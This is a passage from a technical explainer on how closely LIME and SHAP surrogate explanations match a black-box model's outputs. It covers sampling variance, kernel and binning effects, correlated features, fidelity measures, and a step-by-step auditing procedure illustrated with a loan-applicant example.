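A large residual shows that features interact, but the auditor still has to find out whether the interaction makes sense. The occupancy model may not be faulty, because a bright office probably means different things at different times of day, and a good model should take account of that. Kumar and colleagues say nobody has yet established whether residuals help people make better decisions about their models. The calculation needs the value of every coalition, which limits it to about 20 or 30 features.

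### Too many coalitions

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so ten features have 1,024 coalitions and twenty have more than a million. Each coalition requires one query per background record. With ten features and 100 background records, an exact explanation of Charlie's score would take about 102,000 queries, compared with LIME's default of 5,000.

Tree SHAP avoids this problem for decision trees and models built from them. It calculates exact attributions quickly by following the branches of each tree instead of sampling coalitions, so it needs access to the trees themselves as well as the model's outputs. According to the SHAP documentation, it can use either background records or counts of how many training cases went down each branch. The two options can give different attributions, and Mayer and Wüthrich note that Tree SHAP's results usually differ from Kernel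 SHAP's. For some models, including classifiers built with the XGBoost library, Tree SHAP explains the log-odds by default, so its sum will not match the model's probability until the user converts it.

Kernel SHAP works with any model, but it has to sample coalitions if there are many features. By default, the Python package evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature. This covers every coalition for up to 11 features, but only about 0.2% of them for 20. The package then fits the regression to the sample. Another run may draw different coalitions and return different attributions.

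Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured this variation by explaining one prediction from a census income model 250 times. Almost all of the error came from differences between runs rather than consistent bias. They also found that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below, say, 1% of the range between the highest and lowest attributions. The R package uses a similar rule with a default of 0.5% and reports the standard errors.

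Those standard errors measure the variation from sampling coalitions with a fixed set of background records. Drawing new background records can also change the attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on four datasets with different samples of 100 background records, keeping the model and the input the same. In their example, a model trained on German credit data refuses Alice a loan. In one run, the three most important features were the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In another, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

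The two lists have nothing in common, but because of local accuracy, each full set of attributions still adds up to Alice's score when added to its own base value. Hwang and colleagues found substantial disagreement even when the model was confident in its prediction. They don't attribute all of the disagreement to the background records, because their software did not let them fully control the sampling of coalitions.

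In experiments, summarising the background data as a few typical records made the runs more consistent, but the attributions could differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

### Agreement between runs

Paired sampling reduces the variation with less computation. Whenever Kernel SHAP draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which keeps the features that the first coalition replaced. Covert and Lee found that this cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average across four datasets.

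Fumagalli and colleagues explain why it works so well by proving that Shapley values depend only on the differences between each coalition's value and its complement's. In the three-feature example, the coalition {x₂} has a value of 0 and its complement {x₁, x₃} has a value of 1. The additive estimates are 1 and 2. Both are too high by 1, but their difference is right, so the error has no effect on the attributions. In the admissions example, every coalition has the same value as its complement, so both attributions are zero.

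Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired sampling gives exact attributions if features interact only in pairs and the sample contains enough distinct coalitions. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends this result to models with more complex interactions, showing that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same attributions as a paired regression with a term for every pair of features.

Mayer and Wüthrich show that a related method, which samples orders instead of coalitions, needs only one order and its reverse in the pairwise case. In the three-feature example, adding x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order changes the output by 1, 0 and 2. In the reverse order, x₁ changes it by 1, x₂ by 2 and x₃ by 0. The averages are 1, 1 and 1. Any other order and its reverse would give the same averages, so every run would agree, but the additive estimate would still be off by 1 on half of the coalitions.

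## Why are these estimates rough?

A surrogate's estimate can differ from the black box's output for two reasons. First, each run uses a limited random sample of perturbations, so its result may differ from what unlimited sampling would give. Second, even unlimited sampling may give a result that differs from the black box's output. Using more perturbations reduces only the first difference.

| Source of error | Do more perturbations remove it? | What else helps |
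|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes, slowly | Paired sampling, in SHAP |
| A straight-line form | No | A richer surrogate |
| The choice of neighbourhood | No | Another kernel width, or closer perturbations |
| Broken links between features | No | Conditional replacements, which have their own costs |
| The division of the input into parts | No | Parts that match the input's structure |

### Random sampling

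Two runs of LIME on the same target draw different perturbations and so fit slightly different surrogates. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that on tabular data the surrogate's weights converge to fixed values as the number of perturbations grows. They assumed a linear black box, Gaussian perturbations with the same spread for every feature, and no penalty in the regression. The distance from the fixed values shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of perturbations, and Kernel SHAP's sampling error shrinks at the same rate with the number of coalitions.

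In their later analysis of the default package, Garreau and von Luxburg extended the result to any black box with bounded outputs, which includes every model that returns a probability. The guarantee is of little practical use because, for ten features and the default settings, their formula requires more than 10²⁰ perturbations to be 95% sure that the weights are within 0.1 of their fixed values. In their experiments, however, runs with only 5,000 perturbations produced weights close to the predicted ones.

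In an early study, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Zhang, Song and colleagues examined how much LIME's explanations vary. They created a synthetic dataset with eight features. Some of the features sorted the cases into six groups, and within each group three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group, and recorded the top three features each time.

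Different runs of LIME could pick different features. More seriously, in several groups LIME mostly picked the features that determined which group an input belonged to and missed those that mattered within the group. Repeating the runs would not have fixed this. In one group, drawing the perturbations from a distribution a tenth as wide let LIME find the three local features.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. LIME consistently selected the same features, including race and age, which was partly why the researchers considered the explanations trustworthy. But consistency only shows that the sampling error is small, because an error that comes from the neighbourhood or the surrogate's form would be the same in every run.

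### A straight-line form

LIME and SHAP both approximate the model with a sum of one number per feature, so neither can represent a curve like x² or features that matter only in combination. Using more perturbations estimates the best-fitting sum more precisely but doesn't make it fit the model any better.

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest that classifies wines. For the two wines they plotted, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs at any kernel width shown. Their limit on the number of features in the explanation may account for part of the shortfall, but such limits are normal in LIME.

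Perturbations that only switch features on or off can completely hide curvature in the black box's output. When LIME explains an image, it tests each patch in only two states, original and replaced. SHAP does the same with each feature if the background data is a single record. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) uses wave-shaped functions to show what this can miss. A simple case is f(x) = sin(πx), with a target of x = 1 and a replacement value of 0. The output is 0 at both values, so the surrogate gives the feature a weight of zero. An auditor who checked only those perturbations would find a perfect fit, although at x = 0.5 the black box returns 1 and the surrogate predicts 0.

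### The choice of neighbourhood

Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas show how the neighbourhood enters LIME's weights. Rearranged, they say that the weight of a binned feature settles on

weight = (average output when the feature is in the target's bin) − (average output when it is not)

where both averages use the kernel's weights. The kernel can therefore change the answer even if the black box is a straight line.

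In *Explaining the Explainer*, the draws for each feature follow a bell curve around the training average, and the kernel shifts the centre of the weighted draws towards the target's value. A narrower kernel shifts it further. If the centre lands exactly in the middle of the target's bin, the values inside the bin have the same average as the values outside it. A linear black box then gives the same average output inside and outside the bin, so LIME gives the feature a weight of zero, however much the black box relies on it.

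Suppose a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target's value is 0.5. With quartile bins, the target's bin runs from 0 to 0.67, with its middle at 0.34. The weighted draws are centred at 0.5 / (1 + ν²), where ν is the kernel width. This centre matches the middle of the bin when ν is about 0.69, and the feature's weight in the explanation is then zero. The weight has one sign for narrower kernels and the opposite sign for wider ones.

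Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with the black box 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight irrelevant features, using 10,000 perturbations per run. At a width of 1, the weights for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the black box is equally sensitive to both features. At a width of 0.53, only the weight for x₂ disappeared.

The package's default kernel avoids this problem for linear black boxes. It only counts how many features fall outside the target's bins, so it discounts all values outside a bin equally, and the width drops out of the formula. For other black boxes, a weight can still vanish at certain widths.

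Very narrow kernels fail in another way. When Gaudel and colleagues set the width to 0.1 for one of their wines, nearly all of the kernel's weight fell on the target itself, so LIME gave every feature a weight of zero. The surrogate was then a constant, which must be close to the model's output for the target. The gap at the target would therefore be tiny, even though the explanation was empty.

Their remedy is to draw perturbations near the target instead of drawing them widely and discounting the distant ones. But a random forest's output changes in steps, so perturbations that all stay on one step again give weights of zero.

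Han and colleagues proved a more general result, which they call a "no free lunch theorem". They treat LIME, Kernel SHAP and six other methods as ways of fitting a simple model g, from some class G, to the black box f over a neighbourhood. Let

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs of the loss between f and g ]

The quantity d(f, G) is the worst error of the best simple model. Under the theorem, every explanation has a worst error of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood, however well it fits its own. The main condition is that the loss is zero only when the simple model and the black box agree throughout the neighbourhood. For x² between 0 and 2, the best line is off by 0.5 somewhere, so every line is off by at least that much somewhere.

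If the black box belongs to G, then d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Otherwise, no explanation is best on every neighbourhood. This may not matter in practice, because the proof relies on an input where the surrogate does badly and a neighbourhood built to contain it. That input could be far from the target or unlike any real case. The theorem still rules out calling an explanation the best without saying which neighbourhood it is for.

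Han and colleagues' experiment is closer to practice. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country and explained 100 of its predictions with seven methods. They then changed the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME and Kernel SHAP were in the better group. When they added random noise instead, two methods that use the network's slopes did better. Each method did well on the kind of change it was designed around, so a fidelity score partly measures whether the tester's neighbourhood happens to be similar to the method's.

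How much an explanation reveals outside its neighbourhood depends on what the auditor already knows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) compares the black boxes that a user would consider possible before and after seeing an explanation. The common methods are uninformative if the user assumes little or nothing about the black box, but become informative if the user can assume that it is simple or robust. The auditor has to get that assumption from somewhere other than the explanation.

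### Broken links between features

Features in real records are often correlated. LIME's default sampling for tables and Kernel SHAP both ignore these correlations, so they can create unrealistic records for the black box to score, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year career. The black box had no such records in its training data, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, but both methods still fit their surrogate models to that output.

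In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) proposed drawing the replacement values conditionally on the values SHAP keeps. They tested this on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true attributions. With three correlated features and a linear black box, Kernel SHAP did worse than every conditional method once the correlation passed 0.05. With ten features and a more complex black box, the average error per attribution was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, 1.181 for Tree SHAP and 0.199 for the best conditional method.

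They also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from bank transactions. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most according to the conditional method but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

These error figures depend on a disputed choice by Aas and colleagues to define the true attributions as the conditional ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this definition is wrong. In their view, explaining an algorithm means asking how its output changes when someone changes one of its inputs. Changing one input to a program does not change the others, even if the features are linked in the world. They conclude that SHAP should draw the replacements independently of the values it keeps.

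In the paper's example, the black box is f = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and they are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. For the target (1, 1), independent drawing gives x₁ an attribution of 0.5 and x₂ an attribution of 0. Conditional drawing gives each of them 0.25, so x₂ gets credit even though the black box ignores it, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

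| Features kept | Average output, independent | Additive estimate | Average output, conditional | Additive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The choice also affects the gap. With independent drawing, the estimate is right for every coalition, as expected for such a simple black box. With conditional drawing, the gap is −0.25 on two of the four coalitions, only because the features are linked in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the general pattern. Under independent drawing, what the additive form doesn't capture reflects interactions inside the model, while under conditional drawing it reflects dependence between the features. An auditor who wants the gaps to reflect the black box therefore has a good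 reason to draw independently, but then has to watch for gaps caused by impossible inputs.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues think that the right choice depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant, they favour independent drawing. They trained a model on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the independent ranking. That was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the independent attribution measures exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average.

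Their second case favours conditional drawing. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it gave some credit to genes that the model had left out when it used correlated ones instead. Here the researcher uses the model only to learn about biology.

Conditional drawing may also help detect bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without giving it people's body mass index, but the index still received some credit because it was linked to other features. Conditional attributions could similarly show that a lender's model relies on stand-ins for a characteristic the lender deliberately left out.

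The dispute is still open. Conditional drawing requires a second model of how the features depend on each other, which can also be wrong, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the expectations it has to estimate "non-trivial". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both options cause serious problems. Sarpong and Commey list a compromise that intervenes on features but accepts only realistic combinations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another, which uses knowledge of which features cause which, when that knowledge is available.

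### The division of the input into parts

LIME's surrogate works with parts of the input, such as bins, words or patches of an image, so it misses any variation within a part. For tables, this causes an error even when the black box is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that in general the error at the target does not shrink to zero, however many perturbations LIME draws. The surrogate's estimate converges to the black box's output for an average member of the target's bins. If a black box subtracts 0.01 for each month of loan duration, and the draws in the target's bin average 15 months, the estimate for a 12-month loan will be 0.03 too low.

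The number of bins also affects the estimates. Suppose a user chooses five bins instead of four, and a feature's values are spread evenly on both sides of the average. The middle bin then has the same average as all the others together, so if the black box is linear, LIME gives the feature a weight of about zero for any target in that bin. This problem doesn't arise with four bins because there is no middle bin.

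*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, if the black box is smooth, the weight LIME gives a patch of an image is close to a sum of integrated gradients over the patch's pixels. Integrated gradients measure a pixel's effect by following the model's slope as the image changes from a blank version to the original. Because the weight is roughly a sum, pixels that raise the output can cancel out pixels in the same patch that lower it.

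*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) measured how much LIME's explanations of scanned pages depend on how the page is divided. The researchers trained a neural network to sort documents into 16 types and applied LIME to invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused. They compared superpixels from Quickshift and SLIC, two standard algorithms that divide a page by colour and position, with boxes around each piece of text, a plain grid, and combinations of boxes and grid. They measured consistency as the average rank correlation between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means every run ranked the parts in the same order.

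| Division of the page | Consistency between runs | Local R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Much of the difference in consistency is sampling error. With a finer division, the regression has to estimate more weights from the same number of perturbations. Consistency improved as Telnoff and colleagues increased the number of perturbations from 100 to 8,000, and it improved faster for divisions with fewer parts. The plain grid was the most consistent even though its cells are placed without regard to where the text is, so the number of parts may matter more for consistency than whether they are meaningful.

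Local fit was weak even with the best division, which used text boxes with the rest of the page as background. Its R-squared was only 0.571, so the additive surrogate left over 40% of the variation unexplained. Quickshift had a higher R-squared than SLIC, although it was much less consistent. Overfitting might explain this, since a regression with many parts can fit noise. Han and colleagues point out that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not test the surrogate on held-out perturbations.

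How the pages were divided also affected whether LIME found a known fault. Many of the documents carry identification codes specific to one document type, and earlier studies had shown that models use these codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages, and on 15 of them LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important part. With SLIC, the code was among the top five parts on only five of those 15 pages. Its average rank on the other ten was about 39, which they attribute to superpixels that merge the small code with its background. An auditor who read only the top five parts would have missed the shortcut on those ten pages.

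## How is the gap between estimate and output measured?

An auditor can measure the gap at the target input alone or over a neighbourhood around it, and can report it in the output's own units or relative to the error of a constant guess. These choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same surrogate, and there is no standard for making them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. One group consists of methods for comparing a surrogate's outputs with the black box's, and 34 publications propose such a method.

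### At the target input

The simplest measure is the absolute difference at the target x:

size of gap = |g(x) − f(x)|

Let f be the black box and g the surrogate. For Charlie, the loan applicant, the gap between g's estimate and f's output was 0.0435. This measure needs no extra queries, and it is easy to read because it is in the same units as the output.

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018) point out in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* that a surrogate can match the model's output exactly at the target and still explain nothing. Their example is a constant surrogate, like the one a very narrow kernel produces, which can be arbitrarily wrong nearby. They argue that a local explanation should predict how the output responds to changes in the input, so the test should use inputs drawn from around the target. For SHAP, the gap at the target is even less informative, because the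 full set of attributions always adds up to the output.

### Over a neighbourhood

The usual alternative is the mean squared difference:

D(g, f) = average of (g(z) − f(z))² over inputs z drawn from the neighbourhood

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, call this measure "neighborhood-fidelity", although a lower value means a better fit. Its square root is in the same units as the output. Shrestha and colleagues report this root, calculated on 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set distance of the target.

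For probabilities, Burger derives a concrete meaning for the squared gap from the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the black box's probabilities were exactly right, using the surrogate's probability instead would worsen the Brier score by (g − f)² on average. In Charlie's case, that is 0.0435², or about 0.002.

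The mean squared gap may be low only because the black box's output hardly changes in the neighbourhood. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), a workshop paper, notes that the average squared error of the best linear fit cannot exceed the variance of the model's outputs there. If the outputs are nearly constant, even a surrogate with no features gets a low score.

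The gap may also be small because the developer trained the model to make it so. Plumb, Perer and colleagues add the squared gap between the model's output and a local linear fit to the training loss. This improved the fidelity of later explanations by at least 25%, with little or no drop in accuracy.

The black box x² from the LIME example shows how the measures can conflict. The target is 1, and the neighbourhood consists of 0, 1 and 2 with equal weights.

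| Surrogate | Gap at the target | Mean squared gap | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 | 0 | 3.33 | −0.15 |
| Tangent, 2x − 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Best-fitting line, 2x − 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The gap at the target is zero for both the constant and the tangent, although only the tangent shows the effect of changing x. The best-fitting line scores best on both neighbourhood measures, but it is the only one of the three that is wrong at the target.

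### Relative to a constant guess

R-squared measures a surrogate's improvement over always guessing the black box's average output. LIME's local R-squared does this with the kernel's weights. Burger generalises the idea as Target-Model Skill:

TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

where r is any reference predictor the auditor chooses. As with R-squared, a perfect copy scores 1 and a surrogate no better than the reference scores 0, while a worse one scores below 0. In Burger's experiment, r is the black box's average output on the perturbations used to fit the surrogate. If r is instead the average output on the inputs used for scoring, the skill is the same as an R-squared on those inputs.

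Relative scores hide the size of the errors, as two made-up black boxes show:

| Black box's four outputs | Size of every gap | Mean squared gap | Skill over the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −1 |
| 0.10, 0.90, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

The surrogate with errors of one percentage point scores far lower on skill than the one with errors ten times as large, even though few lenders would care about errors that small. An auditor who reports the skill therefore needs to report the raw gap too.

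A high R-squared can also mislead, according to the *LIME* page in the documentation of eli5, another Python library that implements LIME. The generated inputs may be too easy and uniform, or the kernel may give most of them so little weight that the remaining area is too small to be interesting.

R-squared values from different software may not be comparable either, even for the same black box and target, because the software may weight perturbed table rows by different distance measures. The Python package uses Euclidean distance. According to its manual from the tidymodels project, the R version uses Gower distance by default, which scales each feature's difference by the feature's range.

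Even within one program, R-squared doesn't rank cases in the same order as the gap at the target. Of the five iris flowers in the R package's documentation for *LIME*, the one with the smallest gap doesn't have the highest R-squared.

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* averages LIME's R-squared over all test cases. The average is reasonable for comparing methods, but an auditor looking for odd outputs needs the individual scores, because a good average can hide a few very poor fits or a consistently worse fit for one group of people.

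### LEAF, an early attempt at a standard

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF, a Python framework that scores LIME and SHAP explanations on the same measures. Three of them compare the surrogate with the black box:

- **Local concordance** is max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|) at the target, using only the K features shown to the user.
- **Local fidelity** compares the two models' yes-or-no decisions on perturbations around the target. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of the surrogate's yeses that are right with the share of the black box's yeses that the surrogate finds.
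- **Prescriptivity** moves from the target to the nearest input at which the surrogate's estimate is 0.5, then checks how close the black box's output is to 0.5 there.

The limit of K features matters because SHAP's guarantee covers only the complete sum. In the paper's worked case, a random forest uses ten features, mainly personality traits, to predict whether someone is a frequent caffeine user. For one person its output was 0.72. Amparore and colleagues kept the four largest SHAP attributions, which brought the sum to 0.67. They ran each method 50 times, with these average results:

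| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Local concordance | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Local fidelity | 0.762 | 0.375 |

LIME's concordance of 0.78 means that its estimate differed from the output by about 0.22 on average, roughly four times SHAP's error. LIME did twice as well as SHAP on local fidelity, but SHAP did better on prescriptivity, so its four features were a better guide to changing the forest's decision.

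Amparore and colleagues acknowledge that their fidelity measure may favour LIME. They take its perturbations from LIME's own sampling scheme, and LIME fits its weights to minimise the squared gaps on such perturbations. Kernel SHAP instead fits average outputs over coalitions of features, so the measure tests it on a task it was not designed for.

SHAP also has to go through a conversion before it can take this test. An attribution says how much a feature contributed at the target, but not what happens at other values. Amparore and colleagues turn it into a slope:

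wᵢ = φᵢ / (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where φᵢ is the attribution, xᵢ is the target's value and μᵢ is the background value. If the target's value is close to the background value, the slope can be extremely steep. Suppose the attribution is 0.05 and the two values differ by 0.1. The slope is then 0.5 per unit, and a perturbation that moves the feature by two units changes the estimated probability by a full 1.0. Some of SHAP's low fidelity may come from this conversion.

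Fidelity also depended heavily on the type of black box. On the caffeine data, it was high only for linear models, logistic models and, with LIME, random forests. It was very low for neural networks and support vector machines with both methods. A low fidelity score for a neural network is therefore weak evidence that one particular output is unusual.

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, object to the F1 score. With a threshold of 0.5, F1 counts an error when the black box returns 0.51 and the surrogate 0.49, although the two nearly agree. It also treats 0.51 and 0.99 as agreeing, although they are far apart. The comparison is also unbalanced, because most perturbations near a target belong to the target's class.

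They propose this measure instead:

local fidelity = average of 1 − |f(z) − g(z)| / C over the neighbourhood

Here f(z) and g(z) are the full lists of class probabilities, and C is the largest possible distance between two such lists. The pair 0.51 and 0.49 now scores 0.98. But the new measure still depends on the neighbourhood. LIME's score rose when Sevillano-García and colleagues divided images into more patches. They attribute the rise to the altered images being closer to the original.

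### Close to the target and far from it

*ABLE* (2025) says that a local model should be accurate in the "immediate vicinity" of the target. Most fidelity scores cover a much wider area, and the fit can be considerably worse near the target than further out.

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, tested LIME on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points. They trained a random forest to tell the crescents apart, then measured LIME's fidelity to the forest on new points spread evenly inside a circle around the target point. Fidelity was significantly worse in small circles than in large ones. For three targets in different parts of the data, LIME's dividing lines had similar slopes, as if it had described the overall boundary between the crescents each time.

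They measured this with the AUC, the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random point the black box classifies as positive than to a random point it classifies as negative. Random guessing gives 0.5. On a credit dataset, LIME averaged 0.67, while surrogates fitted to points around the nearest part of the decision boundary averaged 0.85. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a surrogate that halved every probability could still score a perfect 1.

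Burger's first experiment measures the same effect in probabilities. The black box was a neural network trained on 2,000 half-moon points. Burger chose 50 targets where the network's output was between 0.49 and 0.51 and drew Gaussian perturbations around each. Burger then fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 of the perturbations as the surrogate and tested it on another 4,500.

| Distance from the target | Share of test points | Mean squared gap | Skill over a constant |
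|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The mean squared gap between estimate and output was twice as large near the target as it was overall. The typical error in probability was about 0.33 near the target and 0.23 overall. At the targets themselves, the average gap was 0.19, so an output of 0.50 might be estimated as 0.31 or 0.69.

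The overall score conceals this because it is a weighted average of the scores for the three regions:

0.043 × 0.109 + 0.174 × 0.084 + 0.783 × 0.044 ≈ 0.054

The closest region contributes less than 0.005 to the total. Doubling the surrogate's squared gap there would raise the total only to about 0.058.

The imbalance gets much worse with more features. The same kind of Gaussian sampling puts 4.4% of points within 0.3 of the target with two features, about one in 8,000 with five, and fewer than two in a billion with ten. For a loan application with ten features, an ordinary test sample would contain no close points, so the auditor has to generate them.

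Burger repeated the fit using the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions, and the error near each target hardly changed. But every target was on the network's decision boundary, where its output probably changes fastest, and the surrogates were ordinary logistic regressions without LIME's distance weights. The experiment shows that the fit near the target can be poor even when the overall score is good, but not how often this happens with LIME on typical inputs.

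### Impossible and unlikely inputs

A fidelity score also means little if the inputs behind it could never occur. Burger's second experiment separates impossible inputs, which break a known rule, from unlikely ones, which only combine values in an unusual way. The share of impossible inputs is

L = (number of perturbations that break a rule) / (number of perturbations)

Burger calls this "probability leakage". The test used five features from US census records: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. The rules were that age, gains and losses can't be negative and that weekly working hours can't exceed 168. Burger drew 5,000 perturbations for each of 250 people.

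| Method | Impossible inputs |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | 72.9% |
| Gaussian noise that keeps the features' correlations | 73.2% |
| Resampling from the 150 most similar real records | 0% |

Capital gains and capital losses account for most of this. If a person has neither, random noise makes each value negative half of the time, so the chance that at least one is negative is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. Keeping the correlations doesn't help, because the noise can still push either value below zero.

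The 73% figure does not apply to LIME in general. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six census features that did not include capital gains or losses, only 0.2% of the perturbations were physically impossible. Another 4.5% described people the dataset excludes, such as those who work no hours. Burger turned off LIME's binning for this test. The default binning should prevent most negative values because it keeps each draw within the edges of a bin.

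Noise that keeps the correlations between features helps avoid unlikely inputs. Burger tested this on breast cancer records, in which the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise produced unusual combinations 66.4% of the time, compared with 11.7% for noise that kept the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both rates were about 7%. An auditor therefore needs one check for broken rules and another for unusual combinations.

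Impossible inputs don't prove that a surrogate is wrong. As Burger notes, someone testing a model's robustness may want strange inputs. They are a problem when an explanation is supposed to describe real applicants but its score is computed from applicants who couldn't exist.

### Real records against LIME's own perturbations

In the third experiment, Burger tested whether the source of the perturbations affects the explanation and its fit. The black box was a random forest trained on the six census features. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted several surrogates with LIME's regression, changing only the inputs used to fit them. One set of inputs came from the 150 most similar training records. Burger made other sets by shuffling the columns of those records, which kept individual values realistic but broke the links between features. The last set came from LIME's sampler. Burger then scored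 every surrogate on the 50 most similar records not used in training or fitting.

| Source of the fitting inputs | Mean squared gap | Average gap at the target | Top feature changed | Unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | (baseline) | 4.2% |
| The same, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| The same, all columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
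| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

Shuffling the columns changed the most important feature for one person in five but barely affected the fit. Two surrogates can therefore match a black box equally well but give different explanations for its output, and no fidelity score can then show which explanation is right.

LIME's own sampler gave a mean squared gap nearly three times as large, and the top feature was different for nine people in ten. The gap was larger in all ten random splits of the data. Burger warns that the comparison doesn't isolate one cause, because LIME's perturbations covered a wider range than the real records, came from the whole population instead of similar people, and didn't preserve the links between features. The shuffling result suggests that broken links alone explain little of the difference.

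The test also suited the resampled surrogates because it used data on real people similar to the target, the kind of data those surrogates were trained on. A test on large hypothetical changes might have favoured LIME's sampler.

Some of the gap may also come from estimates that cannot be probabilities. With LIME's sampler, 18% of the surrogates' estimates on the test records were below 0 or above 1, compared with 4% for the real records. An auditor who finds a wide gap should therefore first check that the estimate lies between 0 and 1.

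### A procedure

Burger's recommendations can be turned into a procedure for Charlie's loan application:

1. **State the inputs of interest.** The explanation might be meant to cover real applicants similar to Charlie, or hypothetical changes to Charlie's own application. These call for different test inputs, and a surrogate that does well on one set may do badly on the other.
2. **Score the surrogate on fresh inputs.** The R-squared from the lime package isn't enough, because it reuses the fitting perturbations. With the intercept and feature weights, the auditor can calculate the estimate for any new application and compare it with the black box's output. For SHAP, the fresh inputs are coalitions that the regression didn't use.
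3. **Score it near the target as well as overall.** The auditor should generate extra applications that differ only slightly from Charlie's, and report their scores separately from the overall score and the gap at the target. Each score should appear both in units of probability and as an improvement over a constant guess.
4. **Check that the perturbations are possible.** For loans, the rules might be that no duration is negative and nobody has worked for longer than they have been alive. The auditor should report the share of perturbations that break a rule, and separately the share that are merely unusual.
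5. **Repeat the fit with new perturbations.** If the top feature changes from run to run, a good fidelity score doesn't make the explanation reliable. For SHAP, Shapley residuals can also show which features' attributions hide interactions.

Burger advises against combining these results into one score, because the weight each deserves depends on what the explanation is for.

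## How large must a gap be to call for further study?

A gap calls for further study if it is too large to come from random sampling and larger than nearly all the gaps on ordinary cases that the model handles well. The auditor has to work out both limits for each system, because the usual size of a gap depends on the black box, the settings of LIME or SHAP, and the scale of the output. In Burger's experiments with LIME's own sampler, the average gap at the target was 0.19 for the neural network and 0.089 for the random forest. A limit of 0.1 would flag an average case from the neural network but not from the random forest, although neither model had a planted flaw.

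### Cut-offs that researchers have chosen

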